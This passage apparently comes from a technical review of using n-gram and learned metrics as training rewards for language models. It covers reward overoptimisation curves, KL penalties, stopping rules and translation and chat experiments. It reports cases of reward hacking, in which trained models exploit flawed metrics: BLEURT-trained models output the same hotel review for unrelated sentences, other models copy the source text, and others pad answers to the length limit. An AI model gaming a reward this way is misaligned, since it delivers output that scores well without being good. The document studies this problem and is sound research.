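For pairs of summaries from the large supervised model, ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences no better than choosing the longer summary did. For pairs from the model trained on feedback, it did no better than chance. Those pairs were probably harder to judge, since labellers also agreed with each other less often, but the reward model still did clearly better than chance.

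The drop probably occurred because the feedback model's summaries had become better than the human references. Labellers preferred them about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length, so similarity to the reference was no longer a sign of quality. Exploitation of the metric can't explain the drop, because nobody had trained the model to raise ROUGE. Training on human feedback also slightly lowered ROUGE on Reddit posts, although people liked the summaries better.

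Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test the effect of optimising each metric. For each post, they drew up to 2,048 summaries from the small supervised model, kept the one with the highest ROUGE or reward-model score, and asked labellers to compare it with the reference summary. Best-of-N depends only on how a metric ranks texts, so differences in scale between metrics don't affect the comparison.

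With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level than with any of the three reward models, then declined much faster. ROUGE did worse even though it used the human reference for each post, which the reward models did not have.

If the proxy and quality were jointly normal, agreement of 57.7% would imply a correlation of about 0.24. Choosing the highest-scoring of 2,048 summaries would then raise quality by about 0.8 standard deviations, and a larger N would raise it further. The decline seen instead shows that the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores were worse than the overall correlation would suggest.

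A copy of the reference gets a perfect score on a reference-based metric such as ROUGE, so fully optimising the metric would only match the reference's quality. But labellers preferred the small feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time.

Learned reward models can also fail when optimised too hard. Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a series of models against an early reward model, letting each move further from the starting model than the last. Labellers preferred the first models' summaries to the starting model's, but quality then fell while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The most heavily optimised summaries were long and full of quirks, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. Using a learned reward delayed the decline and raised peak quality,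 but optimisation still had to be stopped before quality fell.

### Formulas for the rise and fall

Human comparisons are too expensive for tracing many such curves in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

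With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The term $\alpha d$ grows with the square root of KL, as the normal model predicts, and the $\beta$ term bends the curve down. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between $\alpha d$ and the proxy's faster rise as regressional Goodhart, and $\beta$ mostly as extremal Goodhart.

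Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-N at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show when the peak has passed.

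Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so one could optimise against them further. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model was therefore no more resistant to a flawed reward, at least over this small range of sizes.

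Because the gold judge is a model rather than a person, the curves don't show any mistakes it shares with the smaller models, or any differences between its labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues fitted the formulas only to learned reward models. ROUGE's early peak resembles a curve with a large $\beta$, but they did not estimate the constants for ROUGE, BLEU or GLEU.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

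Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the design to ask how far one can optimise a reward model trained on a given amount of data. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons, they prove that the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{\text{KL},\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

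where $p$ is the share of all texts that are possible answers to a given prompt. The second limit comes from the same arithmetic as best-of-N. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ texts, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, so they can't support a better choice than the best of that many random draws.

They tested this with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and reward models trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. When the labels had no noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. Returns diminish quickly under either fit. Raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

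Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed KL divergence should grow in line with $\log M$. An n-gram metric has no $M$ to increase. The nearest equivalent would be more references per prompt, which Aouad and colleagues did not test.

### What KL penalties do

If quality rises and then falls, an obvious precaution is to limit how far training can go. Early translation and summarisation systems did this indirectly by mixing in likelihood training. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

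$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ sets the strength. On average, the logarithm is the KL divergence. They gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from settling on a single way of writing, and it discourages outputs that are very different from those the reward model learned from.

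With this penalty, the ideal model gives each text a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Only the starting probability and the reward matter. Of the three budget sentences from earlier, the true but clumsy paraphrase gets a GLEU reward of 0.38, the false sentence with "rejected" gets 0.65 and the garbled one gets 0.41. Suppose the starting model writes the true one 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time.

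| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | True | False | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 85.9% | 12.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 30.8% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A strong penalty keeps the false sentence rare only because it keeps the model's whole output distribution close to that of the starting model. It would hold back a better sentence with the same GLEU score and starting probability just as much, because the metric still determines which sentences become more likely and the penalty only limits how far the model moves.

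Gao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved in KL divergence. A stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would, and did not raise the peak gold score. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. A penalty can also be useful for other reasons, as in Elmakies and colleagues' speech experiments, where training broke down without one.

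If the proxy is informative, the penalty always prevents some improvement in quality. In the normal model, where optimisation does no harm, the ideal model raises the proxy by $1/\lambda$ standard deviations and quality by $r/\lambda$. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore halves the improvement without preventing any harm.

Choosing a KL limit is also hard. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further. A limit that suits one method may therefore be much too tight or too loose for another. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change can affect quality a great deal.

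### When to stop

Early stopping avoids the need for a penalty but requires some way to recognise when translation quality has peaked. The Google team stopped when BLEU on development data no longer improved. This check can detect when a model has memorised its training sentences, but not when it is exploiting flaws in BLEU, because the score then keeps rising.

Karwowski and colleagues devised a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in true reward if one knows the largest possible angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as another step could lower the true reward for some direction within that angle. In the summary example, it would stop when only filler could still increase. Because the rule guards against the worst case, it can also stop training when further optimisation would have helped. In their tests, this lost between 10% and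 44% of the reward on average. Nobody knows the angle for a metric such as ROUGE.

Measuring quality directly needs fewer assumptions. For best-of-N, Gui and colleagues use answers already marked right or wrong. On half of the data, they check whether the top-scoring answers are worse than average, and if so they choose a limit on N. They then test on the other half whether the limit helps. This worked on the real data, though a simple measure of ranking accuracy was about as good at predicting where a limit would help.

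The same approach would work for a model trained on BLEU or ROUGE, with people comparing outputs from several points in training. They would have to judge new outputs each time, because ratings of the starting model's texts don't cover the kinds of text that training has since made common. This brings back some of the cost that the automatic metric was meant to save. The ratings can also be used to retrain a reward model, whereas with a fixed n-gram formula they can only show when to stop. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model $k$ times during training would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances are additive.

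## Whether a metric that agrees better with people makes a better reward

BLEU and ROUGE agree only weakly with readers on individual texts, so an obvious remedy is to train on a metric that agrees better. People preferred the resulting texts in several experiments, but in others the model learned to produce texts that the better metric badly overrated. For example, one translation model ended up translating many unrelated English sentences into the same German hotel review.

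A reward has to agree with people on ordinary outputs, resist exploitation, and give usefully different scores to one model's outputs for the same prompt. A correlation coefficient combines these properties into one number or leaves them out. Suppose 80% of the variance in quality comes from some prompts being harder than others, and 20% from differences between outputs for the same prompt. A metric that measured only prompt difficulty would have a correlation of 0.89 with quality (the square root of 0.8). But it would give every output in a GRPO group the same score, so the model would learn nothing. The correlation may also fail to show whether a metric can be exploited, because the texts that would exploit it are so rare that a sample of ordinary outputs may not contain any.

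### A reward learned from ratings of summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. A person wrote one of the five summaries and machines wrote the other four. Five crowd workers had rated each summary. Böhm, Gao and colleagues counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the best two for its article. The table shows how well several scores agreed with the ratings. BLEU-2 is BLEU without the 3-grams and 4-grams.

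| Score | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Share of its "good" picks that were good | Share of good summaries it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.278 | 41% | 44% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 0.297 | 39% | 43% |
| BLEU-2 | 0.301 | 0.312 | 41% | 45% |
| BLEU (up to 4-grams) | 0.311 | 0.307 | 41% | 45% |
| Similarity of BERT representations | 0.312 | 0.335 | 44% | 48% |
| Learned reward | 0.505 | 0.531 | 56% | 61% |

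The learned reward uses the language model BERT to turn the article and the summary into lists of numbers, from which a small network computes a score $r$. It does not use the reference. Training adjusts the network so that, for two summaries of one article, the probability

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

is high when raters gave $y_1$ the higher score. The human ratings were not enough on their own. When Böhm and colleagues replaced BERT with simpler ways of representing the text, the same network reached a rank correlation of only 0.318 or 0.354, little better than BLEU.

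They then changed the reward in an existing summariser, which picks sentences from the article and has a separate network rephrase them. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating was 1.75 with the original ROUGE reward and 2.20 with the learned one. The learned reward gave the better-rated summary for 75% of the articles, against 15% for ROUGE. ROUGE-2 fell from 17.8 to 17.4, and the number of repetitive summaries fell from six to two.

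In a comparison of three systems on 30 articles, the ranking by ROUGE-2 was the reverse of the ranking by human raters. The system trained on the learned reward had the highest average rating, 2.52, and the lowest ROUGE-2 score, 18.1. Of the two systems trained on ROUGE, one had a rating of 2.27 and a ROUGE-2 score of 18.2, and the other had a rating of 1.66 and a ROUGE-2 score of 18.7. The lowest-rated system wrote the longest summaries, and four of its 30 contained redundant sentences.

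These evaluations are small but clearly favour the learned reward. However, they are a weak test of whether it resists exploitation. Training changed only which sentences the summariser picked, so it could not produce the broken fragments that ROUGE training had produced in other models. With the learned reward, Böhm and colleagues also capped summaries at 1.2 times the reference length, which ruled out very long ones.

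They argue that a good reward need not be a good evaluation metric. An evaluation metric should rank texts of every quality and type, whereas a reward can be specific to one task and mainly has to separate the best outputs from mediocre ones. ROUGE-2 did this poorly, since summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as summaries with lower ratings.

### Partial credit in translation

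A metric can also give credit for synonyms without learning from any human ratings. *Beyond BLEU* trained translation models on SimiLe, which represents a sentence by the average of the vectors for its word fragments. A model learned these vectors from 16.8 million pairs of paraphrases, so "passed" can earn credit for being close to "approved". For a reference $r$ and an output $h$,

$$\text{SimiLe} = \left(e^{\,1-\max(|r|,|h|)/\min(|r|,|h|)}\right)^{\alpha}\cos\left(g(r),\,g(h)\right),$$

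where $g$ is the average vector, $|r|$ and $|h|$ are the lengths, and $\alpha$ is 0.25 or 0.5. The length penalty came from trial and error. With similarity alone, the models wrote long sentences and repeated words, and a penalty on long outputs alone made them write short ones.

The similarity part of the score had rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.53 with human ratings of individual translations from two earlier WMT evaluations, compared with 0.13 and 0.10 for BLEU. Raters then scored 200 English translations from each source language from 0 to 5 for how much of the reference's information they conveyed.

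| Into English from | Likelihood only | BLEU reward | SimiLe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

SimiLe did better than BLEU in three languages, but its lead over plain likelihood training was statistically significant only for Russian. For Turkish, it was significantly worse than both. All the ratings are low, so the raters were comparing poor translations.

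SimiLe training also raised BLEU more than BLEU training did in all four languages. For German, BLEU went from 27.52 to 27.95 with the BLEU reward and to 28.28 with SimiLe. This is probably because BLEU more often gives two translations the same score, and a model learns nothing from such ties. Among eight candidate translations of a German sentence, SimiLe gave different scores to 99.0% of the pairs and BLEU to 85.1%.

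SimiLe nevertheless has an obvious flaw, because the average it uses does not depend on word order. The nonsense sentence from earlier, "on friday the new budget approved the committee", contains the same words as the reference, so it gets a perfect SimiLe score as long as the words split into the same fragments. Its GLEU is 0.54. Writing the reference twice also leaves the average unchanged, and with $\alpha$ at 0.25 the length penalty only lowers the score to 0.78. The doubled sentence has a GLEU of 0.45.

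This may have contributed to the Turkish result, where the SimiLe model often repeated itself. The flaw did little visible damage in the other languages, probably because training gave the model little chance to exploit it. The candidates were the eight most probable outputs of a model that could already translate, and likelihood training made up 20% or 30% of the objective. *Beyond BLEU* also cites a 2010 comparison by Cer and colleagues on older statistical systems, which found that the most effective and stable metrics for training were not necessarily the best for evaluation.

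### Two outcomes for BLEURT

BLEURT, a version of BERT, goes further than SimiLe in that it was trained to predict human ratings of translations from the output and the reference. Shu and colleagues tested it as a reward in the same experiment as smoothed BLEU. For Japanese to English, the average BLEURT score rose from 0.154 to 0.202, while BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. BLEU fell by just over one point each for German and Russian.

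The table shows how often a majority of raters judged the BLEURT-trained model's translation better or worse than one from the starting model or the model trained on smoothed BLEU. The other comparisons were ties.

| Into English from | Compared with | Meaning: better / worse | Fluency: better / worse | Completeness: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | starting model | 21% / 19% | 17% / 20% | 23% / 12% |
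| German | BLEU-trained | 24% / 17% | 24% / 21% | 20% / 25% |
| Russian | starting model | 26% / 19% | 22% / 22% | 25% / 18% |
| Russian | BLEU-trained | 24% / 24% | 22% / 20% | 27% / 15% |
| Japanese | starting model | 26% / 29% | 24% / 22% | 22% / 20% |
| Japanese | BLEU-trained | 33% / 29% | 23% / 27% | 29% / 26% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that training with BLEURT improves completeness. Across the three languages, the BLEURT-trained model's output was more complete than the starting model's for 23% of sentences and less complete for 17%. With about 150 sentences, a gap this large would occur by chance around 30% of the time. On meaning, BLEURT had a smaller lead over the starting model (24% to 22%) than smoothed BLEU did, but beat smoothed BLEU when raters compared the two directly (27% to 23%). The evidence is too noisy to say which reward was better.

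The Japanese result is more informative about BLEU. Training on BLEURT changed an average of 12.3 tokens per sentence and lowered BLEU by eight points, but raters saw little difference in quality. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores fell. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. They also noticed that BLEURT could give very different scores to two sentences that differed only in a rare surname.

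Another experiment went much worse. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training with several metrics in turn. The table shows how much each English-to-German score had changed when the training metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. BERTScore compares BERT's representations of the individual words in the two texts.

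| Trained on | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |

For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the BLEURT-trained model wrote the same clumsy German text praising a hotel's location and staff instead of a translation. For another 386, it wrote a nearly identical version. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was the letter "a". Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations. They traced this one to the translation model's training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews, and suspect that BLEURT's training data had the same bias.

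BLEU and GLEU cannot fail in this way because a hotel review gets credit only for the n-grams it shares with each reference, and a perfect GLEU score requires exactly the same n-grams as the reference. In this experiment, though, training on BLEU brought no improvement because the starting model already had the highest BLEU score.

The direction of translation probably explains much of the difference between the two BLEURT experiments. Shu and colleagues' models all translated into English, and Yan and colleagues found no collapse in that direction either. BLEURT's failures were in translations out of English. The length of training also mattered. BLEURT peaked after 100 steps for German to English, but kept rising for 5,750 steps for English to German. COMET rose along with BLEURT early in the English-to-German run, so stopping then would have avoided the collapse.

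COMET, another network trained on human ratings, did not collapse in these tests. Its agreement with people on ordinary translations would not have predicted this, because BLEURT had also agreed well with them. Yan and colleagues found the flaw in BLEURT only because scores on other metrics fell, and they warn that this method would miss a flaw that all the metrics share. They did not ask people to rate the translations.

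Giving likelihood training a weight of 40% or 60% prevented the collapse, and so did combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET. Yan and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied the translations were. It was 6.58 with BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 translations used equally often, and 11.55 with either combination, the value for 3,003 different translations.

### Exploiting a top-ranked metric

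Similar failures have appeared with newer metrics and large language models. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models on languages with few reference translations, so they needed a metric that uses only the source text. They chose a version of Google's MetricX that had agreed best with human ratings in the 2024 WMT evaluation. It scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect.

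The metric missed some gross errors. For an English sentence about gymnastics that was meant to be translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes' training −2.05. An exact copy of the source could get a perfect score, and models trained on the metric alone learned to repeat it in some language directions.

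Liu and colleagues therefore added two checks. One identifies the language of the output. The other looks for pairs of words in the source and the translation that correspond in meaning, and calculates precision and recall from the number of pairs. The combined reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong,}\\ \text{MetricX} + 20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Invented content lowers precision and omitted content lowers recall, as with n-grams, but the matching works across languages and accepts any wording. Copied source words match themselves perfectly, so the program removes passages in the wrong language before calculating $F_1$. One model trained this way scored far higher than LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, over 1,414 language directions.

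If a reference is available, an n-gram metric closes some of these loopholes with little computation. A Korean sentence or a copy of the English source shares almost no n-grams with a Chinese reference. However, a good Chinese paraphrase may also share few.

### BLEU, COMET and mixtures of the two

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 13,000 examples of translation between English and Chinese, using BLEU, CometKiwi (a relative of COMET that uses no reference) or their sum as the reward. The table shows the English-to-Chinese results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

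| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| CometKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| BLEU + CometKiwi | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |

Each reward did best on its own kind of metric, except that adding CometKiwi to the reward gave a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone. This also happened in Chinese-to-English translation. SimiLe had the same effect in *Beyond BLEU*. A second metric may help by distinguishing between outputs that have similar BLEU scores.

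With a stronger starting model, training on the BLEU reward could lower scores on learned metrics. In Chinese-to-English translation, it raised the BLEU score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 18.23 to 23.56 but lowered CometKiwi from 68.27 to 65.35 and xCOMET from 84.99 to 82.12. Feng and colleagues report no human ratings for these models, so it is unclear whether readers would also find the translations worse.

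Other teams have kept a measure of word overlap beside a learned reward. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) uses

$$r = r_{\text{learned}} + 0.05\,\text{BLEU} + r_{\text{format}},$$

and describes BLEU as "a stable lexical signal". The weight of 0.05 looks tiny, but BLEU runs from 0 to 100 here, while the learned reward typically lies between −3 and 3. A difference of 20 BLEU points therefore counts as much as a full point of the learned reward. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combines xCOMET with a language model's score and with the share of the reference's key terms that appear in the translation, because xCOMET may overlook specialist terminology. Even so, its models tended to write repetitive text late in training.

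Combining rewards does not always give a better result. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) measured translation between Tibetan and Chinese by semantic similarity, which gave an advantage to rewards that included similarity. The best score came from a similarity reward plus a check on the output language. Adding BLEU to these lowered the score to 0.618, below the 0.638 from BLEU and the language check without similarity. BLEU and similarity without the language check scored only 0.231, and dropping the check led models to mix the two languages.

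Finer scores can also hurt training. *R1-T1* (2025), which trained translation models with COMET, warns that COMET's continuous scores may make updates unstable and slow learning. The risk is greater under GRPO, which magnifies small score differences within a group. If eight translations are equally good, BLEU might give them all the same score, but a learned metric might score them a few thousandths apart, and the model would learn from differences that don't reflect quality.

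### A small metric and a larger reward model

The same problems arise when models answer questions and follow instructions. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares four rewards, each used separately to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. The first two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third was PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter network that compares an answer with a reference and was trained on 19,000 human and machine ratings. The fourth was a 3-billion-parameter reward model that uses no reference and was trained on 80,000 preferences.

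Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, without seeing which model had written them. The paper gives an overall average and an average for each of three datasets. Since each dataset supplied 50 prompts, the mean of the three dataset averages should equal the overall average, but it does not.

| Reward | Human rating, overall | Human rating, mean of three datasets | GPT-4's rating | Words per answer |
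|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.27 | 3.59 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.31 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.49 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.36 | 3.55 | 3.98 | 258 |
| Larger reward model | 2.55 | 2.52 | 3.99 | 710 |

PrefBERT ranks first among the four rewards whichever human figure is right, but its lead over ROUGE-L is either 0.05 or 0.35 points. Whether ROUGE-L improved on the starting model also depends on which figure is right. The raters may have been able to recognise some answers by their formatting, since 81% of the PrefBERT model's answers used structured formatting, compared with 22% of the ROUGE-L model's.

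The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training. Li and colleagues suggest that its signal was too weak, which would explain why the ROUGE-L model's answers remained generic and sometimes repetitive. The larger reward model's scores rose with answer length, and by step 60 the model trained with it was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. The human raters disliked the padding, but GPT-4 rated these answers the highest of the four, so without human ratings the experiment would have favoured the most damaging reward.

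### When the reward also influences the evaluation

GPT-4 was not used in training, but it seems to have rated long answers more highly, as the reward model did. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, study a similar problem in translation, which they call metric interference. Once a metric has been used to produce a translation, its score for that translation is no longer independent evidence of quality, and scores from related metrics can be misleading too.

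In their main experiment, a translation model generated 20 candidates per sentence, and minimum Bayes risk decoding chose the candidate most similar to the others according to a given metric. They did not test reinforcement learning. These are the results for English to Chinese.

| Metric used to choose | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most probable word at each step) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
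| BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores raised COMET by 1.16 points. Between ordinary systems, a gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the better-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but here BLEU and BLEURT both fell. In the 2024 WMT evaluation, automatic metrics ranked a system that chose its translations by COMET first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them.

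Evaluating with an n-gram metric instead does not solve the problem. In comparisons involving this COMET-tuned system, Pombal and colleagues found a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828 for COMET itself, 0.820 for xCOMET and 0.596 for the character-based chrF. COMET was biased towards the system but still agreed with people better than chrF. They also used other metrics to predict what COMET would have scored without interference. This corrected score was no more accurate than the original over all systems, and only slightly more accurate among the strongest ones (0.685, compared with 0.678).

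Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select the training data. Training on examples chosen with CometKiwi instead of at random raised BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16 and improved every other metric. Pombal and colleagues expect a metric to cause less distortion when it influences a model through training than when it is used to choose the model's final outputs. The hotel reviews and copied source sentences are reasons to doubt that this always holds for reinforcement learning.

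Gehrmann takes a more favourable view of learned metrics and says that the move from measuring word overlap to measuring meaning has greatly reduced reward hacking. He also found that researchers working on evaluation metrics and those working on reward models rarely cite each other, with fewer than 10% of citations crossing between the two fields. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, compared their reward models with ROUGE but not with the meaning-based metrics available in 2020. Their best-of-N test, in which quality fell early under ROUGE, therefore doesn't show how far those metrics could have been optimised before quality fell.

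## BLEU as a reward for instruction following

The strongest recent evidence for BLEU as a reward comes from a NeurIPS 2025 paper on chat models. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU matched chat users' judgements almost as often as large reward models did, and that training on BLEU improved benchmark scores nearly as much as training on a reward model. But in their longest runs, supervised training on the reference answers used to compute BLEU did as well or better, so most of the benefit may come from the references.

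### Agreement with chat users

On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Chang and colleagues sampled about 900 of these votes, leaving out ties and very short or very long texts. They had other language models answer the same questions and used those answers as references. The table shows how often each method chose the answer the user preferred.

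| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small Qwen model | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

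The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but its detailed results give 77.6%. BLEU is below both figures. With about 900 votes, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so BLEU's lead over the length rule is not due to chance.

The 74% agreement is much higher than the 62% that the best smoothing method achieved on pairs of translations. The chat pairs were probably easier to judge, since the answers came from different models and users had a clear preference. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with the higher BLEU score gave the same figure as the reference, 6.1 billion, while the other gave several wrong figures. Agreement may be lower within a GRPO group, as in translation.

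Long references made BLEU less reliable. Across reference models, agreement correlated at −0.78 with the difference in length between references and answers. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which hide the useful differences.

The brevity penalty may be another cause. Suppose two answers have 200 and 220 words and the same n-gram precision. If the reference has 320 words, the penalty makes the longer answer's score 16% higher. If the reference has 900 words, it makes the score 51% higher. With very long references, BLEU is therefore closer to a rule that picks the longer answer.

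BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning in a larger analysis of 18,219 votes, probably because the same result can be written in many ways. An answer of "0.5" gets no credit if the reference has "1/2". BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did, but the study did not cover ROUGE-2 or GLEU.

### Training on hard prompts

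For the training experiment, Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public collection called Tulu 3. Each prompt has one reference. People wrote 45.2% of the references, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers had each starting model answer all the prompts and kept the 5,000 answers with the lowest BLEU scores as the "hard" set.

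They then trained copies of each model with GRPO for one pass through the hard prompts, drawing eight answers per prompt. One copy received BLEU as its reward and another the score of the 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the two Qwen models, a third copy received a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows average scores over four chat benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
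|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with a random reward raised the larger Qwen model's average by one point, compared with ten for BLEU, and made the smaller model worse. This shows that the information in BLEU mattered. In mathematics, by contrast, random rewards had produced large gains for a related Qwen model.

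BLEU nearly matched the reward model on average. The largest gap was on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, where the larger Qwen model scored 70.8 when trained with BLEU and 76.8 when trained with the reward model. On the other three benchmarks the two were within a point of each other. BLEU was also much faster to compute, with a fast implementation taking 0.0008 seconds to score an answer, compared with 0.039 seconds for the reward model.

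The comparison with supervised training is less favourable to BLEU. In the main results, BLEU beats a single pass of supervised training on both Qwen models. But GRPO takes 1,250 steps to get through the 5,000 prompts, far more than the supervised pass. When Chang and colleagues gave supervised training the same number of steps, it beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller one, and tied on Llama. They note that no comparison between the two methods is completely fair. For example, equal steps do not mean equal computation, because GRPO also generates its own answers.

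Reinforcement learning with BLEU is partly imitation. If a stronger model wrote the reference, BLEU rewards the weaker model for using the same phrases. The experiment shows that BLEU can transfer some of the references' quality, but not that it works better than supervised training, which copies the references directly.

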